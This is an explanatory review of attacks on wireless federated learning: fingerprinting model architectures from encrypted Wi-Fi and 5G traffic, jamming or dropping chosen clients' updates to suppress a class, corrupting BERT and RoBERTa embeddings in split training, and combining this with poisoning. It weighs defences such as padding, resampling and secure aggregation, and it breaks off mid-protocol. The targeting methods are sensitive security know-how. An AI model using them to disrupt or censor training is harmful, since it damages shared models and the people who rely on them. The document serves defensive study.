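Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, ran the clients and the server on one computer, with no radio link. They trained classifiers to tell CNN traffic from RNN traffic and tested them on 23 recordings. One classifier got all 23 right, and two others got 22 (about 95.7%).

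The group then moved to a real Wi-Fi network in *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), connecting a Windows laptop, a MacBook and a small embedded computer to a server and recording the encrypted packets at the access point. They split the recordings into segments of 250 to 300 seconds. One classifier used broad statistics, such as packets per second, and another used finer detail, such as how often each packet size occurred. A further classifier combined the two results.

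The F1 score combines *precision*, the share of traces labelled "CNN" that really came from CNNs, and *recall*, the share of real CNN traces that the classifier found. A perfect score is 1. When all the test traffic came from kinds of model the combined classifier had been trained on, its F1 was 0.99 for CNNs and 0.98 for RNNs. When the test included other kinds, the scores fell to 0.91 and 0.88. The classifier still found every CNN trace, but about 15% of the traces it labelled "CNN" came from something else.

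All the CNNs in this experiment trained on images, and all the RNNs on sequences such as heart traces and motion-sensor readings. The classifier may therefore have recognised the kind of data or task as much as the architecture. The kind of data is itself useful to an attacker, but the classifier could misidentify a CNN trained on sensor readings. The attack also relied on an observer at the access point and on devices that kept a fixed hardware address.

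### Recognising a model over 5G

On 5G, an outsider has neither the packets nor a fixed address to work from. FLINT, the July 2026 attack by Shuvo and colleagues, uses only the scheduling messages. Their testbed had one base station, three clients and a separate receiver. They call the attack passive, but preparing it involved a brief exchange with the base station, which an operator could in principle notice.

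A phone gets a new temporary identifier whenever it reconnects, so the listener first has to work out which identifiers belong to the same phone. FLINT does this mainly from timing. A phone holds only one identifier per connection, so two identifiers that are active at the same moment must belong to different phones. An identifier that appears just after another goes silent probably belongs to the same phone. For example, if identifier A is active from 0 to 100 seconds, B from 50 to 200, and C from 100.3 onwards, then A and B must belong to different phones. C overlaps with B and starts 0.3 seconds after A stops, so it probably belongs to A's phone. After longer silences, FLINT also compares how often the base station scheduled each identifier and how much of that traffic was uplink.

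In a ten-minute recording of 39,669 messages, this method assigned all eight identifiers to the right phones, but only three phones were present. In a busy cell, several phones may reconnect within the same second, so timing alone would leave more candidates for each match.

The receiver also misses some messages, so FLINT estimates the usual length of a round and, where a gap is much longer, fills in the rounds the receiver probably missed. It then analyses each 300-second stretch with three classifiers. The first measures whether activity comes in sharp bursts or slower swells. The second measures the rhythm of the rounds, including their spacing, size and regularity. The third tracks how the rounds change from one to the next. A final classifier learns how much weight to give each result.

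The table gives the F1 score for each family of model and the average over the three families (the *macro F1*).

| Method | CNN | RNN | Transformer | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad statistics adapted from FLARE | 0.825 | 0.880 | 0.798 | 0.834 |
| The same, with missing rounds filled in | 0.819 | 0.947 | 0.865 | 0.877 |
| FLINT without filling in | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.887 | 0.862 |
| FLINT, rhythm only | 0.864 | 0.981 | 0.881 | 0.909 |
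| FLINT, all three analyses | 0.895 | 0.978 | 0.918 | 0.930 |

Using rhythm alone gave a score of 0.909. Adding the other two analyses raised it by 0.021, which is no more than the standard deviation across the test runs. Filling in the missing rounds made a larger difference. Most of the remaining errors were confusions between CNNs and Transformers.

Accuracy rose quickly as Shuvo and colleagues lengthened the listening time from 60 to 300 seconds, then levelled off. Undisturbed rounds on their testbed took 26 to 44 seconds, so five minutes covers roughly seven to eleven rounds. FLINT therefore suits devices that train continuously. Phones in Google's older keyboard training took part so rarely that five minutes of listening would have caught at most one upload from a given phone.

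### Traffic that is not training

FLINT does badly on traffic from outside the three families. Shuvo and colleagues set the classifier to reject any stretch of traffic for which its confidence was low, with a threshold chosen to keep about 90% of familiar traffic. It rejected only 11.1% of the unfamiliar traffic, which included other models and ordinary background use. Since the same threshold rejects about 10% of familiar traffic, the confidence score hardly separates the two.

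If three of 100 active phones in a cell are training, then at that rate FLINT would wrongly label about 86 of the other 97 as training a CNN, an RNN or a Transformer. An attacker would need another way to find the three phones. FLARE handled unfamiliar traffic better, perhaps because each of its classifiers had learned to separate one model family from everything else.

### Comparison with apps and websites

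Yoon and Hong (2024), in *Scalable and Robust Mobile Activity Fingerprinting via Over-the-Air Control Channel*, used the same scheduling messages to distinguish eight video, music and calling apps on a 5G testbed, although their receiver caught only about 5% of the messages. Accuracy was 87.7% with 20 messages and 98.7% with 160. Collecting 40 messages took about two seconds for Prime Video and 130 seconds for Spotify. Yoon and Hong assumed that the person used one app at a time.

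Encrypted radio traffic can reveal to a stranger what an app user watches, whom they might be calling and with which service. In federated learning, it also reveals the timing of training. Because the rounds repeat, someone who has followed a few of them can predict roughly when the next upload will start, which is useful to a jammer.

Encrypting the scheduling messages would not remove the leak. Li and colleagues recognised 78 apps without decoding any message, by measuring how much of the uplink spectrum a phone occupied. This works because the base station changes the phone's data rate per unit of spectrum only slowly, so a wider signal means more data. They did not test federated learning, but a model update is a long uplink transmission, and their method reconstructed uplink traffic better than downlink traffic.

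Their classifier's F1 was above 0.95 when it was trained and tested under the same radio conditions, but fell below 0.06 when it was trained only on strong signals and tested on poor ones. Adding simulated poor conditions to the training data raised F1 to 0.63 in the worst case and to at least 0.89 in moderate and good conditions. FLINT's score comes from a single laboratory cell, so a classifier trained there might be much less accurate elsewhere.

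Controlled tests can overstate how well website fingerprinting, the oldest of these attacks, works. Many methods exceed 90% accuracy in the laboratory. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Single Perspective*, trained eleven of them on one day's traffic from 102 websites and tested them on recordings from up to 16 months later. The best got 69% right and the worst 37%. Training traffic may change more slowly than web traffic, because a model usually keeps its size for the whole run while websites change their pages. But a software change that compressed the updates would alter the traffic pattern immediately.

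### What an attacker gains from knowing the architecture

The model's architecture hints at the type of training data, since a CNN suggests images and an RNN suggests text, speech or sensor readings. An attacker who knows the architecture can also mount other attacks, such as training a substitute model of the same family and using it to design inputs that fool the real one. Gradient inversion needs both the model and a readable update, but 5G encryption normally prevents outsiders from reading updates.

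The benefit to an attacker is limited. "CNN" covers many architectures, and FLINT does not recover the number of layers or the parameter values. If training is open to the public, an attacker can join as a client and receive the full model, so the leak matters more in a closed group, such as several hospitals or a company's machines.

Knowing the architecture can also help an attacker disrupt training with fewer resources. In the FLARE experiments, Shuvo and colleagues cut one client's connection to a third of the speed its model needed and measured how long training took to reach 90% accuracy. Training time rose by 109% for a CNN but only 20% for an RNN. When the attacker mistook the CNN for an RNN, the delay was just 0.1%, probably because the RNN needed 384 Mbit/s on average and the CNN only 216. A third of the RNN's speed is 128 Mbit/s, which is still more than half of what the CNN needs.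 Mistaking the RNN for a CNN caused a longer delay than identifying it correctly, but the attack took about 167% more resources.

With FLINT, Shuvo and colleagues then jammed the uplinks of selected clients. In synchronous training, the server waits for every selected client before it updates the model, so one blocked client delays everyone. Jammed rounds took 243 seconds on average for the CNN, up from 44, and 195 seconds for the RNN, up from 26. Total training time rose by 152% and 157%, respectively. Round times returned to normal as soon as the jamming stopped, and final accuracy changed little, at 89.4% with jamming and 89.2% without for the CNN, and 90.5% with jamming and 91.8% without for the RNN. If the server ended each round at a deadline, it would avoid most of the delay but lose the jammed clients' data.

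In asynchronous training, the server updates the model whenever a client's update arrives, so jamming does not stop training. It did raise the test loss, which measures the model's error on data held back from training. Some updates never arrived, and others arrived late and were based on an old version of the model. The CNN recovered from a short burst of jamming within a few updates, but under continuous jamming its loss rose 6.66 above that of the undisturbed run.

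The RNN's loss kept climbing for about 15 updates after the jamming stopped. The loss averaged 1.47 above the undisturbed loss for updates sent during the jamming and 0.83 above it for updates sent at other times. By the end, the gap had shrunk to 0.16 and accuracy was almost the same (62.6% against 62.8%).

The FLINT experiments compare jamming with no jamming, so they show that jamming harms training. They don't show that the fingerprint made jamming more effective, because they don't compare an attacker who knows the architecture with one who doesn't. The evidence that it did comes from FLARE's test with mistaken identities, which ran on Wi-Fi.

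### Padding the updates

If update size reveals the model, clients can make all their updates the same size. Shuvo and colleagues compressed updates where possible, padded them to 5 MB or 10 MB, and ran FLINT on the result.

| Model and padded size | Correctly identified | Wrongly identified | Rejected as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, 5 MB | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| CNN, 10 MB | 85.2% | 0% | 14.8% |
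| RNN, 5 MB | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| RNN, 10 MB | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | 79.8% | 7.1% | 13.1% |

With padding, FLINT no longer correctly identified 20.2% of the samples, and traffic increased by 14% to 89%. Padding protected only the CNNs, mostly at 5 MB, and not the RNNs. This fits the earlier finding that the timing of traffic reveals more than its size, since padding leaves the quiet intervals unchanged. An attacker who retrained the classifier on padded traffic would probably do better.

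Padding makes uploads take longer. If ten phones sharing a 10 Mbit/s uplink padded their 4 MB updates to 10 MB, each round of uploads would take 80 seconds instead of 32.

Hiding the timing as well means sending data on a schedule that does not depend on the model. Defences for web traffic already do this. *Lightening the Load* (Khajavi and Wang, 2025) sorts websites into groups and gives each group its own padding rules. Its most private setting provably prevents any attacker from identifying more than 30% of sites correctly. Settings that favour efficiency cut overhead by 99 percentage points compared with the older defence it builds on, which suggests that the older defence's overhead was high. A federated server already coordinates the rounds, so it could assign fixed upload times, but fast clients would then have to wait for slow ones.

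Li and colleagues suggest that the base station could round up each phone's share of the spectrum to a few standard sizes, such as 8, 16 or 32 blocks. They did not test this. A phone that needed 17 blocks would get 32, wasting almost half of them. For a model update, rounding would partly hide the size of each transmission, but not when the upload began and ended.

### Hiding the transmission itself

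*Covert communication* aims to stop a listener from noticing that a phone is transmitting at all. Xie, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Securing Federated Learning*, propose that a friendly jammer send continuous noise towards the attacker while clients transmit at low power underneath it. The scheme requires the attacker's probability of missing a real transmission and its probability of reporting one that isn't there to add up to at least $1-\epsilon$. Random guessing gives a total of 1, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the attacker can do only slightly better than guessing.

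Xie and colleagues simulated 50 devices in a square 500 metres across. Stricter secrecy made training slower, because the devices had to lower their power and some of the jammer's noise also reached the base station. Training also slowed when the server had less money to pay the jammer. The simulation had a single attacker, and they leave the case of several attackers open.

One argument for covert communication as broad protection is that most attacks start with eavesdropping. However, it would not stop a dishonest client, who can send false updates without eavesdropping.

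Hiding the phone's signal could defeat a listener who measures the uplink spectrum, as Li and colleagues do, but on a 5G network it would leave FLINT's source of information in place. A phone normally needs permission before it sends a large upload, and the base station broadcasts that permission, with the size of the transmission, in an unencrypted message.

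## Jamming or dropping the updates of chosen clients

In tests by Shuvo and colleagues, jamming stalled synchronous training and raised the loss in asynchronous training. If the server instead closes each round at a deadline, the round leaves out any client whose update is blocked. An attacker who can choose which clients to block therefore has some control over what the model learns.

### A lost packet and a lost update

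When interference destroys a packet, the phone sends it again, so the update is only delayed. But if the interference lasts until the server's deadline, the update is lost. The server then averages the other updates and does not flag the loss, because missing updates are normal.

How much the model suffers depends on what the missing client would have sent. Let $p_j$ be client $j$'s share of the training examples in the round, $w^j$ its model, and $w$ the average with everyone present. Rearranging the weighted average gives the average without client $j$:

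$$w^{(-j)} = w + \frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\,(w - w^j)$$

With ten clients of equal size, dropping one shifts the average by 1/9 of the difference between that client's value and the full average. If the full average of some parameter is 3.0 and the missing client's value is 3.1, the average shifts by about 0.01. If the missing client's value is 12, it shifts by 1. Dropping a client with unusual data can therefore change the model much more than dropping one whose data resemble everyone else's.

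The formula covers a single round. Each round starts from the previous average, so a client that an attacker blocks every time never gets to correct the model. A client blocked only occasionally can make up for some of its missed updates the next time it takes part.

A client whose downlink is blocked misses the new global model but can still transmit. If it skips the round, the result is the same as a lost upload. If it keeps training its old copy and uploads that, the server averages in a model that has drifted from the others. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging models trained from different starting points can work badly, so a drifting client may do more damage than an absent one.

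### Jamming one sensor out of ten

*Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2022) is an early paper on this attack. In its setup, ten radio sensors in different places train a shared model for 100 rounds to classify wireless signals, and an attacker can jam only a limited number of sensors per round.

| Attack on one sensor | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|
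| None | 94.4% |
| Uplink, the most damaging target | 84.8% |
| Uplink, target chosen after three rounds | 91.4% |
| Downlink, the most damaging target | 63.1% |
| Downlink, target changing between rounds | 93.5% |

Uplink attacks did the most damage when they targeted the sensor with the weakest local model (the model it could train from its own data), while downlink attacks did the most damage when they targeted the sensor with the strongest.

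A weak local model suggests that a sensor's signals are hard to learn or unlike those at other locations. The global model then depends on that sensor's updates, because no other sensor can replace them. A sensor with a strong local model probably has data that is easier to learn, and other sensors are more likely to have similar data.

Jamming a sensor's downlink lowered accuracy by 31.3 points, while jamming its uplink never lowered it by more than 9.6. If the sensor had merely sat out when its downlink was jammed, the damage should have been about the same in both cases, so the explanation has to involve what it goes on sending. A sensor can fit its data quickly if they are easy, so once it is cut off from the global model it may settle on parameters that suit only its own surroundings. The server then averages those parameters in every round. This conjecture fits the figures, but Shi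 and Sagduyu's accuracy results alone cannot confirm it.

The gap between fixed and changing targets fits the same account. When the jammer moves on, the sensor receives the current global model and its drift ends. (The paper's introduction has these two figures the wrong way round; the ones above follow its tables.)

Jamming the downlink of either of two sensors, including the one with the weakest local model, gave a higher accuracy than the 94.4% reached without an attack. A weak sensor's contribution may hurt the average, so that isolating it helps, but chance is at least as good an explanation. With a test set of 1,000 samples, an accuracy of 94.4% has a standard error of about 0.7 points from the choice of samples alone. The random starting values and the order of training examples add more variation, and Shi and Sagduyu report no repeated runs from which to measure it.

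The 93.5% for changing targets is therefore indistinguishable from no attack, and the 91.4% is borderline. The two large drops are well outside sampling error, but each is the worst of ten single runs, which tends to exaggerate the effect. If local accuracy were unrelated to the damage, the most damaging uplink target would be the weakest sensor and the most damaging downlink target the strongest about one time in 100. That is decent evidence for a pattern, but it comes from one set of ten sensors.

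To pick the right uplink target, the attacker must also know how good each sensor's local model would be, which a radio receiver does not measure directly. When the attacker chose after only three rounds, the attack lost more than two-thirds of its effect.

### Networks without a server

In *decentralised* federated learning, each device sends its model to its neighbours and averages their models with its own, so information from a distant device arrives over several hops. An attacker has no central server to jam, but a device with few neighbours depends heavily on each link.

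Shi, Sagduyu and Erpek (2023), in *Jamming Attacks on Decentralized Federated Learning in General Multi-Hop Wireless Networks*, tested this on five network layouts. The devices again classified radio signals, now into two kinds, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Two jammers with limited range could block about a quarter of the one-way links. Shi and colleagues placed the jammers either at random or to cover the network's weak points, meaning devices with few incoming links and links whose loss would split the network. The table gives the average accuracy over all devices.

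| Layout | Devices | No attack | Jammers placed at random | Jammers at weak points | All links jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 | 94.9% | 93.0% | 76.8% | 72.0% |
| Line | 5 | 88.2% | 88.2% | 70.4% | 70.1% |
| Star | 9 | 84.3% | 83.9% | 64.1% | 80.4% |
| Ring | 16 | 84.1% | 71.0% | 67.2% | 63.7% |
| Grid | 25 | 85.1% | 71.9% | 68.0% | 66.5% |

In the random layout, two well-placed jammers caused most of the damage that jamming every link would cause. Accuracy on the worst-affected device fell from 94.0% to 51.1%, about the same as random guessing. Training converged after 497 rounds without jamming but had not converged after 1,000 rounds with it.

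Placement mattered much less in the ring and the grid, where randomly placed jammers already cut accuracy by 13 points. On the line, the random jammers happened to reach no links, so that row effectively compares an attack with no attack. How much an attacker gains from studying a network therefore depends on its shape, and a defender could reduce the gain by giving poorly connected devices an extra link. A simple rule based on counting neighbours found nearly the same targets as the more computationally demanding search for links that split the network.

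In the star, jamming a few chosen links left the devices at 64.1%, well below the 80.4% they reached when every link was dead and each trained alone. In this attack, a jammed device cannot receive but can still send. Like the sensor with the blocked downlink, it may be passing on a model trained only on its own data to neighbours who average it in. Shi and colleagues instead say these one-way attacks are strong because the jammer doesn't have to use part of its budget to block both directions of a link.

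Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with moving vehicles in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*. They used recorded safety messages from 100 simulated vehicles, 94 of which had data, to train models to recognise vehicles that flood the network with messages. Vehicles that trained alone averaged 68.1%. Exchanging models with whichever vehicles were in range raised the average to 80.0%.

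Demir and colleagues then jammed the vehicles that reached the highest accuracy in the unattacked run. Jamming ten lowered average accuracy by only 0.3 points. Jamming 50 lowered the average to 74.1% and the worst vehicle's accuracy from 70.3% to 56.0%, and jamming every vehicle again gave an average of 68.1%. This decline is gradual, whereas accuracy collapsed when Shi and Sagduyu attacked a single sensor out of ten. One likely reason is that many vehicles on the same roads hold similar data.

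An attacker could not easily know which vehicles would end up most accurate, so Demir and colleagues also chose targets by their number of neighbours, which someone listening nearby might estimate. Jamming 70 vehicles chosen this way lowered accuracy to 69.0%, slightly below the 71.9% that resulted from choosing targets by accuracy.

The vehicle figures are harder to interpret because the paper defines jamming as cutting a vehicle's incoming links, but explains the results partly by saying that jammed vehicles can no longer provide their models to others. The sensor results suggest that the difference between these two attacks can be large.

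Both decentralised studies treat a jammed link as completely lost, whereas a real radio would first try again, lower its data rate or change frequency. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) suggests imitating jamming by imposing a rate of lost messages or forced timeouts in each round, which would at least allow for jamming that only partly succeeds. It also describes a danger in systems that use a blockchain instead of a server, where devices called miners compete to add the next block of records. Jamming the honest miners keeps them from getting the data they need to compete, which raises the chance that malicious miners will control the chain.

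### Interference that corrupts the parameters

Jamming can also alter what a receiver accepts as data. This matters most in *split federated learning*, where each client runs only the first part of the model and a server runs the rest. This suits language models that are too large for a phone. The client turns each word into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it, and transmits the embeddings for every batch of training text. The server finishes the computation and sends back gradients.

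Djuhera, Andrei and colleagues (2024), in *R-SFLLM*, studied a jammer that adds errors to the embeddings on their way to the server. They proved a limit on the harm. If $d$ is the total size of the error in the embeddings, and the training software caps the size of gradients at $\tau$ (a common precaution called *clipping*), then the change in the loss satisfies

$$|L(\hat e) - L(e)| \le \tau\, d + c\, d^2$$

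where $e$ and $\hat e$ are the original and received embeddings and $c$ depends on how sharply the loss curves. Small errors can therefore do only small harm. Being an upper limit, the formula can't show that large errors ruin training, so Djuhera and colleagues tested that by simulation.

Three clients continued training two existing language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on several tasks. The first two rows show accuracy, and the others show F1.

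| Task and model | No jamming | Jamming | Jamming with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two classes (BERT) | 91.9% | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| Relation between sentences, three classes (BERT) | 80.8% | 35.4% | 81.5% |
| Finding names in text (BERT) | 92.2% | 10.1% | 92.7% |
| Finding names in text (RoBERTa) | 93.6% | 9.7% | 89.5% |
| Finding names, small dataset (RoBERTa) | 54.1% | 23.1% | 43.7% |

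On the sentence tasks, the jammed models did about as well as guessing. Jamming one client out of three was enough to spoil BERT's sentiment model. A cruder jammer that spread its power evenly did less harm. Under that jammer, BERT eventually recovered to an F1 of 51% on the name-finding task. Ordinary background noise made almost no difference.

In this defence, the base station learns the direction of the interference, then adjusts its antennas and the clients' transmit power and time slots to avoid it. This restored BERT to its unjammed level on four of the five tasks. On the small dataset, BERT reached an F1 of 51.7%, against 58.5% without jamming. RoBERTa was more sensitive than BERT to the remaining noise.

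Two assumptions favour the attacker. The simulated jammer transmits with about 300 times the power of a client, has 64 antennas against the base station's 16, and may know everything about the channels. More importantly, the server trains on the corrupted embeddings. On an ordinary 5G data link, error checks would catch the damaged packets, so the same interference would stall training or remove a client. This kind of corruption threatens systems that transmit values without such checks, as some proposed schemes do. Djuhera and colleagues also make a generous assumption for the defence by giving it the jammer's direction and exact channel information.

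### Dropping encrypted updates to harm one class

An attacker on the network path, such as one who controls a router, can drop updates without radio equipment. In *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) studied what such an attacker could achieve by dropping encrypted updates it cannot read. In their study, the attacker tries to make the model fail on one class of input while it works normally on the rest. They mention censoring a word-prediction model for a country's minority language as a possible motive.

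The attacker has to find out which clients hold the relevant data. Severi and colleagues assume that it can see which clients take part in each round, that it has a sample of the target class, and that it receives every global model, which anyone can do in an open system by joining as a client. It then checks how the model's loss on the sample changed in the rounds where a given client took part. With $R_j$ for those rounds, $w_t$ for the global model after round $t$, and $\ell(w, D^*)$ for the loss on the sample $D^*$, the client's score is

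$$s_j = \frac{1}{|R_j|}\sum_{t \in R_j}\big[\ell(w_{t-1}, D^*) - \ell(w_t, D^*)\big]$$

Suppose the loss starts at 2.0. It falls to 1.6 after a round with clients A and B, rises to 1.7 after a round with B and C, and falls to 1.4 after a round with A and C. A's score is the average drop in loss over its two rounds, (0.4 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.35. B scores 0.15 and C scores 0.10, so A seems to have the most useful data. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the score uses only the global model and the list of participants.

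It does make the estimate rougher, because every client in a round gets the same credit. The attacker also needs time. With 100 clients and ten chosen at random per round, it takes roughly $100 \ln(100)/10 \approx 46$ rounds for every client to appear at least once. In another of the paper's settings, 15 of 60 clients hold the target class, and only about 5.6% of rounds include none of them, so the attacker rarely has a round without them for comparison. Waiting longer improves the ranking but also lets the model learn the class. Severi and colleagues started the attack on encrypted traffic at round 30. By then, the attacker had identified ten of the 15 clients on average with a collection of encyclopedia articles in 14 categories, but fewer than five with handwritten digits.

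The best-known result comes from the articles, where 15 of the 60 clients held the target category and the attacker dropped the updates of five. The table gives the model's accuracy on that category, averaged over four runs.

| Who can read what | No attack | Five clients dropped | Dropped, with the server's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and server read every update | 87% | 17% | 96% |
| Only the server reads each update | 87% | 22% | 97% |
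| The server reads only the sum | 87% | 32% | 96% |

The often-quoted fall from 87% to 17% is for the case without encryption, which Severi and colleagues do not expect in practice. Encryption hardly helped here, though. The encrypted and unencrypted attacks differed by five points, which is well within the variation between runs. In the lower two rows, the attacker has the same knowledge and no defence is running, so the gap between 22% and 32% can only come from that variation.

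Accuracy over all 14 categories fell from 96% to about 91% or 92%. A loss of 70 points on one category lowers overall accuracy by only five points, so a server that monitors only the overall figure would detect only a small drop. The attack depended on choosing the right clients. On another category, the unattacked model was 53% accurate. Dropping five clients at random left accuracy at 54%, while the encrypted targeted attack cut it to 6%. Under the targeted attack, accuracy on that category was 19% halfway through training and kept falling, which suggests that the model was forgetting what it had learned before the attack began.

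The attack had much less effect on other data. On the handwritten digits, dropping five of 15 clients under encryption lowered accuracy on the target digit from 80% to 78%, and dropping the 15 that ranked highest lowered it to 71%. Accuracy on one class of clothing pictures fell from 95% to 94% when the attacker dropped five clients. The effect was largest where few clients held the class, the class was hard to learn and the score identified the right clients.

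The experimental setup favors the attacker. Each of the 15 clients had 60% of its articles from the target category, and the other 45 had none. If every client held a few examples, dropping five clients would remove little of the target data. Real data fall somewhere in between. Dialects and local place names cluster by region, and an attacker who controls a regional network could reach many of the clients that hold them at once.

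The attacker does not have to observe every client. An attacker who could observe 20 of the 60 clients reduced accuracy on one class of clothing images by 43.6% relative to the unattacked model.

This attack would be harder to mount with a jammer than with a compromised router. A jammer has to be near its target, so an attacker would need many of them to reach clients spread over a wide area. The jammer also has to recognise the same phone from one round to the next, which FLINT achieved, but only with three phones in one laboratory cell. A compromised router may see stable addresses that help it recognise each client.

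### Choosing the useful clients more often

Severi and colleagues propose a defence in which the server calculates the same scores as the attacker but uses them to protect the target class. It doubles the chance of selection for the clients whose participation most improves the model's performance on that class, which lowers the chance for all other clients.

With 60 clients and ten places per round, the 15 clients that hold the class normally fill 2.5 places on average. If the attacker blocks five of these clients, about 1.7 useful updates get through. If the server then identifies all 15 and doubles their chances of selection, they fill five places and about 3.3 updates get through, more than in the unattacked run. This is probably why the defence raised accuracy to 96%, above the 87% reached without an attack. The unattacked model had been trained on too little data from the class, and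 Severi and colleagues note that resampling can help even when nobody is attacking.

The server has an advantage over the attacker when it can read individual updates. When a cryptographic protocol reveals only their sum, the server and the attacker have the same information, but the defence still worked in the article's experiment.

Choosing the remaining clients that hold a class more often can't replace the data of blocked clients, and it fails if every client holding that class is blocked. For that case, Severi and colleagues suggest recruiting new clients with similar data. They tested the defence on the articles with a third of the relevant clients blocked, but in their attack with up to 15 clients dropped, accuracy on one category fell to zero. On the digits, where the attacker blocked six of nine holders in the unencrypted case, accuracy on one digit fell from 92% to 25%, and the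 defence raised it only to 76%.

The server also has to know which class to protect and have its own examples of that class. It could check all 14 article categories, but a keyboard model has no short list of classes, and a group of speakers the server doesn't measure gets no protection.

### Jamming together with poisoning

An attacker who controls a few clients can combine dropping with *poisoning*, which means corrupting the training data or the updates. The attacker removes the honest updates on a class while sending false ones. When Severi and colleagues added five poisoning clients to the five blocked ones in the article experiment, accuracy on the class fell to zero.

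Resampling alone then gave 3%, and clipping each update to a maximum size, the usual remedy for poisoning, gave 0%. Using both gave 94%. Clipping stops a malicious client from outweighing the others by sending a very large update, and resampling brings back the honest data. The combination did less well on the digits. With nine holders, six of them blocked, and six poisoning clients, it recovered 30% without encryption and 88% with it, on a digit that the unattacked model got right 92% of the time.

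Once the server clips updates, the dropping attack does more damage than poisoning, because clipping limits the size of updates but does nothing about missing ones. In one test on the digits with clipping, blocking seven of the 15 clients that held the target digit lowered accuracy on that digit from 80% to 59%. Poisoning with seven clients lowered it to 66%, and the two attacks together lowered it to 40%.

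The vehicle experiments also show that combining the two attacks can do less damage than poisoning alone. Demir and colleagues poisoned vehicles by flipping the labels in their training data. With 47 vehicles poisoned and every label flipped, average accuracy was 66.2%, and jamming 25 vehicles as well cut it to 48.4%. With 70 poisoned, accuracy was 53.1%, but jamming 47 vehicles raised it to 56.2%. They explain that the jamming stopped some vehicles from spreading their misleading models. Because the labels have only two values, flipping them can also accidentally improve a vehicle whose predictions were usually wrong before.

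*Coordinated Jamming and Poisoning Attack Detection and Mitigation* (Barkatsa, Diamanti and colleagues, 2025) addresses malicious devices that jam honest updates and send poisoned ones at the same time. The defence alternates between two steps. The server weights each device's update by an index of how much it contributes to the model, and the devices adjust their transmit power so that their updates get through the jamming.

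The index draws on the *Shapley value*, a game theory concept that measures a participant's contribution by the difference it makes to every possible group of the others. An exact calculation for 20 devices involves more than a million groups. Barkatsa and colleagues use a version in which the amount of computation grows much more slowly with the number of devices.

A contribution index can help a targeted attacker. An honest client with rare data may do little for average accuracy, or even lower it for a while, and a server that gives it less weight for that reason would partly suppress its updates, as the attacker intends. Whether this happens depends on the data the server uses to measure contributions. Adjusting power also has limits, since a phone cannot overcome a jammer with hundreds of times its power, the case that Djuhera and colleagues assume.

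### How this differs from ordinary denial of service

In the article experiment, the clients whose updates disappeared could still use their devices. The attack instead harms people who later ask the model about the missing category, and they may be nowhere near the attacker. Ordinary denial of service harms the person whose link fails, and usually only while the interference lasts. Dropping chosen updates also takes little effort, since blocking five of 60 clients removes only about 8% of the updates.

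It is less clear whether the harm ends when the attack does. Shuvo and colleagues found that the harm in asynchronous training could outlast the jamming, and that recovery depended on the model's architecture and how long the jamming lasted. Severi and colleagues kept dropping updates until training ended, so their results don't show how quickly a model would relearn the class. If training ends during the attack, the harm remains in the finished model.

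Existing jamming detectors look for interference on the radio link. *A Two-Stage CAE-Based Federated Learning Framework for Efficient Jamming Detection* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.92, a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.90 for recognising jammed 5G signals. *On-Device Multimodal Federated Learning for Efficient Jamming Detection* (Panitsas, Ofeidis and Tassiulas, 2025) describes FedJam, a detector that combines images of the radio spectrum with measurements of network performance. On real transmissions with three types of jamming, FedJam was up to 15% more accurate than detectors that use only one of these sources.

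Both detectors are trained with federated learning, so a jammer could interfere with their training too. They can detect that a client is being jammed, but they don't measure whether that client's data matter to the model. They would also miss a router that discards packets, because that produces no interference.

The server could instead record which clients go missing. This could work well in small groups, where the server picks each client often. In a run of 300 rounds with 60 clients and ten places per round, it picks each client about 50 times. If honest clients fail 20% of the time, the chance of five failures in a row is about one in 3,000, so a client that the attacker blocks every time would soon stand out. A client with permanently bad reception would stand out too, and the server would have to tell the two apart, perhaps by asking the client to upload over another network.

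This doesn't work for very large groups of phones. In Google's older keyboard training, the phones that contributed at all did so a little over twice on average, which is too short a history to distinguish an attack from an unplugged phone.

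## Secure aggregation when clients disconnect

5G encryption does not hide a client's update from the server. *Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but not any individual update. In the classic version, clients disguise their updates with random numbers that cancel when the server adds the updates. If one client disconnects at the wrong moment, its numbers don't cancel and the sum is wrong.

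An ordinary encrypted link does not depend on other phones staying connected. Each phone shares its keys only with the network, so when one phone loses its signal, calls and downloads on nearby phones continue and stay secret.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose three clients hold updates of 3, 5 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret number, called a *mask*, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The first and second clients share the mask 7, the first and third share 2, and the second and third share 10.

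| Client | Update | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | +7, +2 | 12 |
| Second | 5 | −7, +10 | 8 |
| Third | 4 | −2, −10 | −8 |

The server adds 12, 8 and −8 and gets 12, which is the true sum of 3, 5 and 4. It can't recover the first client's 3 from that client's masked value of 12 without the masks. Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, and draw the masks at random from the whole range, so the server can't learn anything about a client's number from the masked version alone.

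If the third client disconnects after agreeing on its masks but before sending anything, the server computes 12 + 8 = 20, but the two remaining updates actually add up to 8. The extra 12 is the sum of the masks 2 and 10, which the third client would have subtracted. With full-size random masks, the total would be meaningless, and the server could not use any of the updates that arrived.

### Repairing the sum

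*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the Google protocol that later designs usually start from. To recover when clients disconnect, the protocol relies on *secret sharing*, which splits a secret among several people so that a set number of them can recover it together, while any smaller group learns nothing. For example, the secret 4 can be split among three people, any two of whom can recover it, by choosing a line that has the value 4 at zero, such as $y = 4 + 3x$, and giving each person one of its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 10 and 13. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point alone is compatible with any secret.

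In the full version, the clients and the server exchange messages five times in each training round:

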